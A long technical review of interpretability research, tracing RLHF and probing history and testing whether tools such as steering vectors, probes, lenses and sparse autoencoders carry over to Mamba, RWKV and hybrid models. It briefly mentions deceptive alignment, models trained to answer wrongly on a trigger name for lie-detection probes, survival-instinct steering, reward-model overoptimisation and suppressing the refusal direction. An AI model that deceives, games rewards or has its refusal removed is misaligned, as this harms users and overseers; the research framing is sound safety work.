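P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)) = σ(R₁ − R₂)

Here R₁ and R₂ are the total predicted rewards of the two clips. If they are 2 and 1, the predicted probability that a person will choose the first clip is about 0.73. The formula doesn't depend on what is being compared, so it also applies to two replies to a prompt.

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the method to a version of GPT-2, a transformer with 774 million parameters. They kept the human comparisons, the learned reward and the reinforcement learning, but changed most of the implementation. People now chose between four pieces of text. The reward model started as a copy of the language model with a new output layer, since it had to understand language. They used a different reinforcement learning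 algorithm, PPO, and added the KL penalty on drift from the starting model. The 2017 agents had started from random parameters, so they had no pretrained behaviour to preserve.

When the model was tuned on 5,000 human comparisons, people preferred its positive or descriptive writing to the original model's at least 86% of the time. Summarisation took 60,000 comparisons and went less well. The resulting models, which Ziegler and colleagues call "smart copiers", copied whole sentences from the source, perhaps because some labelers looked for copying as a quick way to judge accuracy.

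Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained their labelers more closely and collected 64,832 comparisons. People preferred their 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had only imitated examples. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, extended the method from summaries to instructions in general. Their contractors first wrote example replies for the model to imitate, then ranked four to nine replies to each of about 33,000 prompts, which gave up to 36 pairs per prompt. People preferred the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

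Some 2017 findings about learning from human feedback carried over to language models better than others. Christiano and colleagues found that people give more consistent answers when comparing results than when scoring them, and Ziegler and colleagues found the same for text. Christiano and colleagues also concluded that people have to keep giving feedback as the agent learns. When all the comparisons came at the start, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points in Pong without trying to score any, which led to endless rallies. On language models, the benefit of continuing feedback depended on the task. Labelers preferred the summariser trained with it 71% of the time over one trained only on feedback collected at the start, but it made no difference when the task was to write in a particular style.

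The method's main weakness carried over too. When Stiennon and colleagues optimised hard against a reward model, its scores eventually became negatively correlated with what people preferred. They point out that researchers had seen similar behaviour with learned rewards in robotics.

Developers have since continued to replace parts of RLHF. DPO dropped the separate reward model. KTO, as described in *InstructionCP* (2024), a paper on adapting language models to new languages, also drops the comparison between replies and needs only a "desirable" or "undesirable" label for each one. But RLHF is still in use, including on hybrid models such as Nemotron 3 Super. Barez and colleagues still count safety-oriented RLHF among the standard safety measures, though they consider it unreliable against deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training while pursuing other aims.

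### Single cells in recurrent networks

Before transformers, one of the most widely used networks for text was the LSTM, a recurrent network whose memory cells follow the rule

cₜ = f · cₜ₋₁ + i · g

Here c is the cell's content, g is the proposed new content, and the gates f and i are numbers between 0 and 1 that set how much of c to keep and how much of g to write.

Karpathy, Johnson and Li (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, trained LSTMs to predict *War and Peace* and the Linux source code one character at a time, then examined what individual cells did. One cell counted line length, starting each line at a high value that decayed until the line break. Others switched on inside quotation marks or comments, or rose with code indentation. The quotation cell kept track of quotations for about 230 characters, although training had passed error signals back over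 only 100 characters.

In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained an LSTM on 82 million Amazon reviews. They fitted a linear classifier to its 4,096 units and found that a single unit tracked sentiment. A threshold on that unit alone classified 92.3% of film reviews correctly, compared with 92.9% using all the units. When they fixed the unit at 1 while the model generated text, the reviews were mostly positive, and when they fixed it at −1, the reviews were mostly negative. In today's terms, they ran a linear probe and then a steering experiment on a network without attention.

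The idea that each neuron stands for one concept has held up less well. A 2023 update to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) cites significant evidence that typical neurons in transformer language models respond to several unrelated things. Researchers now mostly look for concepts in directions that combine many neurons.

Linear probes needed much less adjustment, because researchers train new probe weights for each network but follow the same steps. Alain and Bengio fitted probes to the layers of image classifiers in 2016, and Barez and colleagues list their work among the studies that popularised the method. Other researchers soon used probes to test whether language networks represented syntactic categories, semantic roles or sentence length. According to Elhage and colleagues, probing then became probably the largest line of research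 on the internals of BERT, an early transformer.

### Circuits: from images to text

Research on circuits began with image networks. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) studied InceptionV1, an image classifier, and proposed that networks consist of understandable features, that weights connect these features into circuits, and that similar features and circuits form in different models. Its main example was a family of neurons that detect curves at different angles. *Curve Circuits* (2021) extracted the curve-detection algorithm from the network's weights and built a network by hand that does roughly the same thing.

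Olah and colleagues found curve detectors in four families of image network, but called this evidence anecdotal. If features mostly did not recur across networks, they wrote, researchers would have to focus on a few socially important models and "hope they stop changing every year".

When some of the same researchers turned to transformers, they concluded that the approach had to be "significantly rethought". Attention heads had no counterpart in image networks, and the residual stream had no natural unit of study. In InceptionV1, single neurons are a natural unit because each passes through its own nonlinear function. But if someone rotated a transformer's residual stream so that (3, 1) became (−1, 3), and adjusted every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, the model would behave exactly as before. There is therefore no reason to expect the stream's first entry to mean anything by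 itself.

Elhage and colleagues studied each path from input to output by multiplying out the matrices along it. This worked well on transformers with at most two layers and no feed-forward blocks, where they found the induction circuit. But they made little progress on feed-forward blocks, which hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters.

Superposition, an idea from research on image models, became more important after researchers moved to language models. Olah and colleagues had found a neuron in InceptionV1 that responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs. They suggested superposition as the explanation, meaning that networks spread features across shared neurons to fit more of them in. Sparse autoencoders address this by looking for features that do not line up with individual neurons. Barez and colleagues report that by mid-2024 researchers had used these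 autoencoders on models with billions of parameters.

Some of the original tests for a feature have an obvious equivalent for text, such as collecting the inputs that activate it most. Others do not apply to text, such as rotating a picture to see whether the detector for the next angle activates instead.

### Do attention weights explain anything?

Attention seemed to offer an easier way to explain a model's answers, because the model computes a weight for each token. Researchers mapped these weights and often took a high weight to mean that a token was important to the answer.

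In 2019, Jain and Wallace argued that it was a mistake to treat attention weights as explanations of a model's predictions, since very different weights can lead to nearly the same prediction. For example, suppose two earlier tokens both have the value 2. Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 produce an output of 2, and so do weights of 0.1 and 0.9, so we cannot tell from the weights which token mattered. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that the actual weights can still be informative even if other weights would give the same prediction, and that whether they count as an explanation depends on what we want from one.

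Elhage and colleagues later showed that, in transformers without feed-forward blocks, each side is right under different conditions. A head's attention weights can be taken more or less at face value if it works alone, but they can mislead if it works with other heads. For example, an induction head's attention weights correctly show which earlier token it predicts will recur, but they don't show that it depends on an earlier head that marks positions.

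Attention maps can still suggest what a head might do, but confirming it takes a causal test. They also cover less of a hybrid model such as Kimi K3, where most layers compute no attention weights over individual earlier tokens.

### Which parts lasted?

The table sorts these cases using the scale from the first section.

| Case | Method | Finding | Artefact |
|---|---|---|---|
| **RLHF** | Refitted, with a new reward model, algorithm and penalty | Comparisons still work better than scores, but the need for continuing feedback varies | New reward model for each system |
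| **Single-unit studies** | Refitted to look for directions | Text prediction still produces readable concepts, but seldom one per unit | The sentiment unit and similar cells have no further use |
| **Linear probes** | Unchanged | Much information is still linearly readable, with details that vary by model | New probe weights for each network |
| **Circuits** | Partly rebuilt for attention and the residual stream | Superposition carried over, but curve detectors have no role in text | The curve circuit has no further use |
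| **Attention maps** | Still in use, but only alongside causal tests | A high weight does not prove importance | Each map describes a single input |

None of the artefacts carried over unchanged. Methods lasted best, though usually with some parts replaced, and findings lasted when they were general.

The transformer reduced the value of some of the earlier interpretability work on recurrent networks, because attention moves information in ways that work did not cover. Findings about individual cells are of no use now, and Elhage and colleagues modelled their project on the work on InceptionV1, not on studies of LSTMs. But probing a network's activations and then changing them to see what happens worked on an LSTM in 2017 and is routine on transformers today.

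The loss may also be partly reversible, because recurrent architectures are in use again. The LSTM's update has the same form as the state-space update in the first section, with the forget gate f in the role of A and the input gate i in the role of B. Karpathy and colleagues measured how often each forget gate stayed above 0.9 and found cells that almost never forgot. This measurement has no direct equivalent in an attention layer, but a similar one is possible in a Mamba layer. It might be less informative, since the state of a large Mamba layer holds far too many numbers to inspect by eye. So the claim seems right about artefacts and detailed descriptions of mechanisms, but too strong about methods.

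### How much can these cases tell us?

Five cases are a small sample, and they are not independent. Paul Christiano co-wrote all four RLHF papers from 2017 to 2022, and Chris Olah co-wrote both *Zoom In* and the transformer framework. The methods may have survived partly because the same people kept working on them.

Techniques that survived are also easier to remember. A history of interpretability traces the ancestors of current methods, so it is unlikely to mention a technique that someone tried on transformers and quietly dropped. The true survival rate is therefore probably lower than these cases suggest.

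The changes were also fairly mild, since image classifiers, LSTMs and transformers are all neural networks trained by gradient descent, with activations that researchers can record and edit. Even so, adapting the methods took years. InstructGPT came five years after the Atari experiments, and Elhage and colleagues published their framework in December 2021, more than four years after the first transformer.

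## Do interpretability tools work on state-space and recurrent language models?

Interpretability tools that operate on the residual stream mostly work on state-space and recurrent language models. In 2024, Paulo and colleagues ran the first broad test, on Mamba and RWKV, two language models with a fixed-size recurrent state. They took three methods from transformer research (steering vectors, the tuned lens and probes for true answers) and changed them as little as possible.

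Their best-matched comparison paired a 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba model with BTLM-3B, a transformer pretrained on the same dataset. They also compared steering in a 7-billion-parameter RWKV model and Llama 2 7B, but those two models were trained differently, so differences between them are harder to interpret.

### Steering, lenses and probes

The steering test used multiple-choice questions with two options about seven behaviours, including survival instinct, sycophancy and refusal. One question asks whether the model consents to a change in how it speaks. Steering changed the probability of the targeted answer most for survival instinct on Mamba, by about 0.15, and most for hallucination on BTLM, by about 0.2. It had little effect on sycophancy and refusal.

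These figures come from whichever layer worked best, so they are close to the largest effects the method achieved. The gap between 0.15 and 0.2 is too small, and too dependent on the behaviour, to show that Mamba is harder to steer. On some behaviours, steering affected RWKV less than Llama 2 but more predictably, since stronger steering did not always produce a larger effect on Llama 2.

Paulo and colleagues trained tuned lenses for three sizes of Mamba and a 3-billion-parameter RWKV model without changing the lens design. As on transformers, the tuned lens predicted the next token better than the logit lens at every layer, and its predictions improved steadily with depth. But in Mamba's earliest layers, the lenses mostly returned the input tokens. Mamba uses the same matrix to embed tokens and to score them at the end, so an early activation still looks like the token that produced it.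 Some transformers also reuse the matrix this way, so the effect has little to do with recurrence.

The probing test is the closest to a safety application because it measures whether a probe can recover the right answer when the model gives a wrong one. Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned models on eleven tasks to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it contained "Bob". They trained the probes on easy questions with "Alice" and tested them on hard questions with "Bob". They scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random true case above a random false one, so guessing scores 0.5.

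Difference-of-means probes averaged 0.78 on Mamba and 0.75 on the transformer BTLM, while logistic regression probes averaged 0.76 and 0.69. Scores varied widely by task. On Mamba, the difference-of-means probe scored 0.98 on sentiment but about 0.5 on modular addition and squaring, where BTLM's probes did little better. Mamba scored 0.77 on hard squaring questions when the prompt named Alice, so it could often find the right answer, but no probe recovered that answer when the prompt named Bob. A lie detector with this weakness would be unreliable on either architecture.

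### Steering through the recurrent state

Recurrent models can also be steered through their state. Paulo and colleagues made steering vectors from the state in the same way as from the residual stream, and these worked on both Mamba and RWKV. Steering the state and the residual stream together had a slightly larger effect than steering either alone, but less than the sum of their separate effects.

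They suggest that the edits overlap, since a vector added to the residual stream also changes what the layers write into their states. Overlap alone can't fully explain this, because in a purely linear system two edits in the same direction would still add up. The model's response must also level off as the edits get stronger.

One practical advantage of state edits is that the model carries them forward. In ordinary steering, researchers add a vector at every token while the model writes, but Paulo and colleagues added a state vector only once, just before the reply. A vector made from "Use French" and "Write in English" made RWKV tell a whole story about dogs in French.

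Steering can also improve a recurrent model's performance. In *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026), steered Mamba models consistently outperformed the unmodified ones.

### Tracing facts and names through Mamba

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024) tested whether the methods that locate factual recall in transformers also work on Mamba. They compared Mamba-2.8B with Pythia-2.8B, a transformer of about the same size.

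Their main tool was activation patching. They ran the model on "Michael Jordan professionally played", then on the same prompt with Pelé's name, and saved the activations from the first run. They then repeated the Pelé run with one saved activation put back in, and measured how much of the probability of "basketball" returned:

indirect effect = (p_patched − p_Pelé) / (p_Jordan − p_Pelé)

If the probability is 0.8 with Jordan, 0.1 with Pelé and 0.45 after patching, the indirect effect is 0.35 / 0.7 = 0.5.

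Across 400 facts, restoring Mamba's residual stream had strong effects at the last token of the subject's name in early and middle layers, and at the end of the prompt in later layers, as in transformers. But in Pythia, the feed-forward blocks matter at the subject's name and not at the end of the prompt, and Sharma and colleagues found no component of Mamba with this pattern.

ROME, a technique that inserts a fact by making a small change to one weight matrix, also works on Mamba. It normally targets a transformer's feed-forward block, which Mamba does not have, so Sharma and colleagues tried three other matrices. Each gave good results across a range of early and middle layers, and the matrix that produces the layer's output worked best.

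In another test, a simple linear map replaced the model's own step from a subject to an answer. The map got more than half the facts right for 10 of 26 kinds of fact in Mamba and 11 in Pythia.

Attention knock-out adapted least well to Mamba. In a transformer, researchers can block the flow of information from one token to another. Mamba mixes neighbouring tokens in a short convolution, applies a nonlinear function and merges the result into its state, so there is no single connection to cut. Sharma and colleagues could only block information from a token to all later tokens at once. This less precise test still suggested that facts flow through Mamba much as they do through GPT models. The team speculates that predicting text from left to right leads to this pattern in any architecture, because a model cannot recognise the subject until the end of its name.

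In *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for a counterpart to a circuit that other researchers had traced in the transformer GPT-2 Small. In one example prompt, three friends, Isaac, Lucas and Lauren, go to an office, then Lauren and Isaac give a necklace to someone, and the model has to name "Lucas". A Mamba model with 370 million parameters and 48 layers completes about 96% of such prompts correctly.

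Several tests pointed to layer 39 as a bottleneck. Its convolution moves information about each name one position forward, and its recurrent state then carries the information to the end of the prompt. When Ensign and Garriga-Alonso subtracted one name's average activation and added another's at this layer, the model's output favored the new name more than 95% of the time. An automated search reduced the model to a sparse circuit that still had 88% accuracy. The search does not show what each component does, and the researchers did not determine why the names shift position or what the layers before and after layer 39 contribute.

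*On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (2026) describes a minimal recall circuit that shows a similar shift and may help explain the earlier one. The convolution joins each token to the one before it, and the layer stores the pair in its state under a compressed key. When the first token of a pair appears again, a query retrieves the pair, and the output matrix keeps only the second token. This circuit does the job of a transformer's induction circuit without attention heads.

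A circuit that passes these tests may not be the only one. In *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*, Jiang and Zhang (2026) studied the parts of Mamba that respond most strongly to boundary tokens, such as the start of a text. In Mamba-2, they selected heads in two ways and got two sets of about 250, with only 13 heads in common. Disabling either set did comparable damage to the model's predictions just after the start of a text.

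They had picked the heads by the activity of the gate that controls how strongly each token enters the state, but this gate accounted for little of the heads' effect. Disturbing it raised the model's loss by at most 0.16, while suppressing the output of the same heads raised the loss by 1.5 to 7.3.

Jiang and Zhang did not find this problem in Mamba-1 or in four Pythia transformers. A likely reason is that many channels share one gate in a Mamba-2 head, while each channel in Mamba-1 has its own, though the models also differ in other ways. A localisation method that works on one version of Mamba may thus give misleading results on the next. Jiang and Zhang recommend selecting components with a second method as well, then disabling those that only one method selected. This took only two extra runs in their experiments.

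### Rewriting Mamba as attention

Mamba has no attention weights, but researchers can calculate something similar. Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, expanded the state update over the whole sequence and showed that the influence of token j on the output at token i is

αᵢⱼ = Cᵢ (Aᵢ Aᵢ₋₁ … Aⱼ₊₁) Bⱼ

In the toy model from the first section, A = 0.5, B = 1 and C = 2, so the implicit weights on the three inputs at the third token are 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, 2 × 0.5 = 1, and 2. The inputs were 4, 2 and 1, so each contributes 2 to the output. Adding the 1 that passes straight through gives 7, the same result as before.

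Unlike a transformer's attention weights, the weights in Mamba's maps do not have to add up to one. A transformer layer has one attention map per head, while a Mamba layer has one per channel. Each channel's map is the sum of one map per entry in the channel's state. Ali and colleagues estimate that a Mamba layer with N entries per channel produces about 100N times as many maps as a transformer layer.

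Ali and colleagues averaged the maps over the channels and tested them mainly on image classifiers, by checking whether high-scoring regions covered the object. Raw maps from Mamba classified 67.6% of pixels correctly, compared with 59.7% for a transformer. With a method that also uses gradients, the transformer scored higher, at 79.3% to Mamba's 74.7%. The researchers point out that these scores show only that the Mamba maps are about as useful as the transformer's, not that either architecture is more explainable.

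*Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation* (2024) extends implicit attention to RWKV and Griffin, two other recurrent designs. For language models, the number of attention maps is a serious obstacle. *LaTIM* (2025) notes that a 370-million-parameter Mamba with 48 layers of 1,024 channels produces about 49,000 maps for one input. Mamba-2 produces fewer, but it is still unclear how to combine them into a single picture. The old objection that a large attention weight does not prove a token's importance also applies to implicit attention.

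### Sparse autoencoders for what a layer writes

Most of these tools read or edit the residual stream, and the main thing they miss is the recurrent state. Barez and colleagues still consider it an open question how recurrent states store and update information, and whether they use superposition. Two methods from 2026 read the state more directly.

Young (2026), in *WriteSAE*, built a sparse autoencoder for the updates that a layer writes into its state. The main test model was Qwen3.5-0.8B, a hybrid whose recurrent layers use Gated DeltaNet, a close relative of Kimi Delta Attention. Its state is a matrix S, which changes at each token according to

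Sₜ = αₜ (I − βₜ kₜkₜᵀ) Sₜ₋₁ + βₜ kₜvₜᵀ

The last term is the new write. It multiplies every entry of the key k by every entry of the value v, so a key of (1, 2) and a value of (3, 1) give a matrix with the rows (3, 1) and (6, 2). In Qwen3.5-0.8B this matrix has 16,384 entries, but the 256 numbers in the key and value determine all of them up to a scaling factor. Young gave each SAE feature the same structure, so a feature needs 256 numbers instead of 16,384. This avoids much of the size problem that makes ordinary SAEs impractical for large states.

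The shared structure also allows a direct test of whether a feature captures what the layer wrote. Young replaced the model's write at a given token with the most active feature, at its measured strength, and let the model continue. On 92.4% of 4,851 positions, this changed the final predictions less than removing the write did. At layer 9, the median change, measured as KL divergence, was 0.40 with the feature, 1.09 with no write and 2.02 with a random feature. So one feature preserves much of a write's effect, but far from all of it.

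On Mamba-2-370M, which writes to its state differently, an adapted feature outperformed deletion at 88.1% of positions. On RWKV-7, the rate was 45.3%, no better than chance.

Young also derived a formula for how much a small addition to the state changes a token's score:

change in score ≈ G × (w · q) × (u · o)

Here u and w are the two vectors that make up the feature, G is how much of the addition remains after decay, q is the query that reads the state, and o is the token's row in the output matrix. For eight features that Young examined closely, the formula predicted the measured changes almost perfectly (a median R² of 0.98). For edits aimed at chosen tokens, it predicted the direction of the effect correctly in 84.6% of trials but hardly predicted the size.

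Such edits could still change what the model wrote. Young picked tokens that the model initially ranked between 100th and 1,000th and wrote the matching direction into the state three times in a row, at three times the normal strength. These tokens then appeared in every continuation, up from a third of them. Across all types of target token, the rate rose from 8.3% to 25%, but target tokens that did not fit the context never appeared.

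Other results were negative. On a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model, the same training recipe produced features that beat deletion only 48% of the time, even though they reconstructed the state more accurately than the smaller model's features did. The formula and the text edits both failed on Mamba-2. When Young retrained the SAE from a different random start, fewer than 1% of features reappeared, so a feature's label may not apply in the next run.

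It is also unclear how much the special structure helps. On Qwen3.5-0.8B, Young converted features from an ordinary SAE to the same form, and they did just as well (91.4% against 91.3%). The special structure did help on Mamba-2 (82.9% against 76.3%).

Promising SAE results on recurrent models also need strict controls. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Mamba's Selective Gate in Financial Markets*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) first found that SAE features from a small Mamba trained on share prices perfectly identified rising, falling and sideways markets. But the model's inputs included data used to define those labels, and its training rewarded it for predicting them. After they removed both, the score fell from 1.00 to 0.40, close to the 0.36 for an untrained Mamba. The model was not a language model, but the same mistake is possible with text.

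### The Jacobian lens on the recurrent state

The Jacobian lens estimates which words an activation makes a model more likely to produce, now or later. Wang and Reid extended it to the recurrent state by changing the source of the derivative and keeping the target:

J = E[∂(final residual stream, summed over later positions) / ∂sₜ]

A change in the state can affect the current output and, if it persists, later outputs too. In the toy model, adding 1 to the state raises the current output by 2, the next by 1 and the one after that by 0.5. Wang and Reid's full lens counts all of these effects, while a simpler version counts only the effect on the current output. They fitted both to Mamba-1, Mamba-2 and two variants of Mamba-3, using 1,000 passages of Wikipedia text as in the original recipe.

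They tested the lenses on prompts that require a known intermediate concept the model does not have to write down, such as the result of the first step in a sum. For each prompt, they recorded the best rank the concept reached at any layer. A score of 1 means the concept always ranked first, and 0 means it never ranked in the top 100. The table compares Mamba-2 with Pythia-2.8B.

| Task | Mamba-2 stream, Jacobian lens | Mamba-2 stream, tuned lens | Mamba-2 state | Mamba-2 stream and state | Pythia stream, Jacobian lens |
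|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Two-step questions** | 0.475 | 0.441 | 0.557 | 0.679 | 0.470 |
| **Multilingual** | 0.362 | 0.446 | 0.615 | 0.647 | 0.324 |
| **Order of operations** | 0.460 | 0.666 | 0.795 | 0.807 | 0.736 |
| **Poetry** | 0.029 | 0.036 | 0.101 | 0.114 | 0.063 |
| **Word association** | 0.058 | 0.036 | 0.237 | 0.231 | 0.008 |
| **Typo correction** | 0.303 | 0.279 | 0.706 | 0.714 | 0.377 |

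The state lens beat both residual-stream lenses on every task. When Wang and Reid shuffled the state's entries before reading it, the scores fell to between 0.02 and 0.16, so the advantage does not come just from having more numbers to read. On Mamba-1 and the two Mamba-3 variants, the better state lens beat the residual Jacobian lens on four or five of the six tasks, and adding the two readings together helped on at least five.

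Part of the gap on order of operations (0.795 against 0.460) reflects a weak lens rather than information missing from the residual stream, since the tuned lens reached 0.666 on the same stream. In Pythia, by contrast, the Jacobian lens beat the tuned lens on all six tasks. A tool can therefore run unchanged on a new architecture but no longer outperform simpler tools.

The state also kept some concepts readable for longer than the residual stream did. Wang and Reid asked Mamba-2 about the northern border of the US state where the Space Needle stands. At one layer, the state lens ranked "Seattle" first from the end of "Needle" to the end of the prompt. In the residual stream, "Seattle" dropped out of the top 100 at every layer while the model processed "its northern border", then came back at the end. The opposite happened in a question about the month whose birthstone is the emerald, where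 "May" became readable in the residual stream but never appeared in the state lens's top 100.

Near the end of an 80-word list, an average of 7.5 earlier words appeared in the state lens's top five across the layers of Mamba-1, compared with 6.7 for Mamba-2 and 2.1 for the residual lens in Pythia. Pythia keeps earlier words in its KV cache, which the residual lens does not read, so the lower count doesn't mean that it retains less.

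### Changing the answer is harder than reading it

Wang and Reid also tried to change the models' answers by swapping one concept for another, as in the experiment that replaced "spider" with "ant" inside Claude. On two-step questions, the swap produced the intended answer in 6 or 7 of 90 trials on the Mamba models. Recurrence is probably not the cause, since the swap worked in only 5 trials on Pythia, a transformer. These models are also weak at the task, answering between 19 and 27 of the 90 questions correctly without any edit.

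Part of the problem is that an exchange can push the wrong way. Suppose that the old concept's direction is (1, 0), the new one's is (0, 1), and the activation is (−2, 1). Swapping the two entries gives (1, −2), which has less of the new concept than before. Wang and Reid's alternative always pushes towards the new concept:

x′ = x + |x · a| (b − a)

Here a and b are the old and new directions. The same activation becomes (−4, 3). In the test, Mamba-2 had to name a member of a category, and each method tried to put a different member among the model's top five answers. The exchange succeeded in 114 of 335 trials, and the new method succeeded in 333. The new method also makes larger edits in some cases, so the better direction may not fully explain its success.

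But models often just said the new concept instead of reasoning with it. After an edit from Einstein to Newton, for example, the correct answer to a question about the scientist's first name is "Isaac", not "Newton". Editing more places did not always help. On Mamba-3, the new method produced the requested answer in 16 of 90 trials when Wang and Reid edited only the state, and in none when they also edited the residual stream. Being able to read a concept in the state therefore does not yet give safety researchers a reliable way to control the model.

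### Hybrids and larger models

Hybrids are the models most likely to matter in practice, but coverage of them is incomplete. Wang and Reid included Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, a 30-billion-parameter model that mixes Mamba-2 with attention. On its residual stream, the Jacobian lens beat the logit lens on only one of the six tasks. Adding the state readings improved on the residual lens for four of them. But the attention layers keep information about earlier tokens in the KV cache, which neither the residual nor the state readings cover, so a concept missing from both could still be available to the model.

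When Wang and Reid inserted a word into Nemotron's state and prompted the model to name it, the word was its top prediction in 93 of 99 trials, compared with 4 of 99 on Mamba-2. The prompt already included the beginning of a positive answer, so this does not show that Nemotron would detect an inserted word unprompted.

The other models were small. None of the pure Mamba models in these studies has more than 2.8 billion parameters, while Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion and a different kind of recurrent layer. Young's results dropped between Qwen3.5 models of 0.8 and 4 billion parameters, so success at one size may not carry over to another. The Mamba models that Wang and Reid studied had also not been through large-scale post-training, so their results provide little evidence about concepts that post-training shapes, such as refusal.

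Even the best-matched comparisons between models do not isolate the effect of architecture. Mamba-2 and Pythia were both trained on the Pile, a public text collection, but they differ in their performance on the test tasks as well as in how they carry information forward. The evidence is therefore stronger for comparisons within one model, such as between Mamba-2's state and its residual stream, than for any ranking of Mamba against transformers.

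## Do different architectures represent refusal and other concepts in the same way?

Many interpretability methods run on models without attention, but they may not find the same things there as in models with attention. Wang and Reid, for example, could read unspoken concepts in both Mamba and Pythia, but two models can represent the same concept, such as "Seattle", quite differently.

If models trained on similar data form similar concepts, a finding about how one model represents harmful requests may hold for another with a different architecture. Researchers might also be able to translate a fitted probe from one model to the other instead of fitting a new one. If each architecture forms its own concepts, researchers will have to study each architecture separately.

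### The convergence hypothesis

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, that neural networks represent data more similarly as they become more capable, even when their architecture, training data and type of input differ. Under this hypothesis, the networks are converging on one underlying picture of the world. Part of the evidence was that better language models had activations more similar to those of vision models shown matching images. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming", though researchers disagree about what the models are converging towards.

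The apparent strength of the evidence depends on how researchers measure similarity. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that two common practices inflate similarity scores. Many measures give a positive score even to unrelated random activations, and this score grows with the network's width relative to the number of inputs. Researchers also tend to report the best match among all pairs of layers, which gives deeper models more chances to match by luck. Large models are usually both wider and deeper, so their representations could seem to converge when they don't.

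To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled one model's inputs, so that the activation for a picture of a dog might be paired with a caption about a car. They did this many times to find the score τ that shuffled data rarely exceeds, then rescaled the real score s:

calibrated score = max((s − τ) / (1 − τ), 0)

With a raw score of 0.6 and a τ of 0.5, the calibrated score is 0.2.

They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. Calibration lowered the correlation between a standard measure of overall geometry and the language models' capability from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for a measure of shared neighbours stayed at about 0.85. This measure takes each input's ten nearest neighbours in one model and counts how many are also among its ten nearest in the other. With 1,024 inputs, unrelated models would share about 1% of these neighbours.

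As models improve, they increasingly agree on which inputs are similar, but not on how far apart the inputs are. Gröger and colleagues call this weaker claim the Aristotelian representation hypothesis. Suppose one model places "dog", "wolf" and "car" at 0, 1 and 10 on a line, and another places them at 0, 4 and 9. Each word has the same nearest neighbour in both models, but the distances differ.

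Researchers still disagree about the measures. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the measures in this comparison differ in both scale and what they compare, which makes the contrast hard to interpret. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, attribute the conflicting conclusions to differences between the alignment criteria. They also find that the training procedure and objective determine which criteria independently trained models reliably meet.

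Shared neighbours may not be enough for safety tools such as linear probes, which rely on a direction. Two models can represent the same items as neighbours without having matching directions.

### Do sparse autoencoders find the same features?

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) allow researchers to compare models one feature at a time. Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, did this for a 130-million-parameter Mamba and a 70-million-parameter Pythia on 10 million tokens of Wikipedia. For each Mamba feature, they looked for the Pythia feature with the highest overlap:

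J = (tokens where both features are active) / (tokens where at least one is active)

If each feature is active on six tokens and they have three of those in common, J is 3/9, or about 0.33.

Nagaraj and colleagues describe 99.98% of Mamba's 12,288 features as strongly aligned with Pythia's, but this figure is weak evidence. The match scores were low, ranging from 0.23 to 0.41, and they chose the cutoff for alignment, 0.35, after seeing that range. They also had no baseline for chance. Two unrelated features that were each active on half of all tokens would score 0.33. SAE features are supposed to be active far less often, but without a baseline we can't tell how much of the overlap is accidental. They also mention an earlier comparison by Wang and colleagues, which used correlations between feature strengths and likewise found broad alignment between Mamba and Pythia.

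The few features that matched worst were mostly about formatting. One Mamba feature responded to slashes in web addresses, hyphens and foreign words in capitals, while its closest Pythia match responded only to line breaks after times in tables. Mamba's fixed-size state may force it to combine unrelated details like these. But the Mamba SAE had fewer features than the Pythia one (12,288 against 32,768), which could have the same effect.

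*Semantic Convergence* (Son, Rathore and colleagues, 2025) made a better-controlled comparison, matching SAE features between the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2. On a similarity measure that runs from 0 to 1, matched features reached 0.73 in the middle layers and about 0.35 in early ones, while randomly paired features averaged below 0.04. On another measure, the peak was only 0.22. Because both models are transformers from the same family, the study supports convergence across sizes but cannot test it across architectures.

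SAEs trained on the same data can also learn different features, and almost none of the features in Young's SAE reappeared after retraining. A mismatch between two models' features may therefore come from the SAEs. Tests that transfer a direction from one model to another and then measure behaviour are more informative. Refusal suits these tests because researchers already know a good deal about it in transformers.

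### One refusal direction or several?

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found that a single direction in the residual stream largely controls whether a transformer refuses. Suppressing it made models refuse fewer harmful requests, and strengthening it made them refuse harmless ones.

Two later studies, cited in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026), found more structure in refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) showed that several independent directions can mediate refusal, and Zhang and Sun (2026) separated detecting harm from refusing.

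Joad and colleagues computed directions for eleven kinds of refusal in three transformers with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The categories included hate speech, incomplete requests, requests beyond the model's abilities and requests that treated the model as a person. They compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. In Gemma 2, most pairs scored between 0.4 and 0.6, and some were close to 0.

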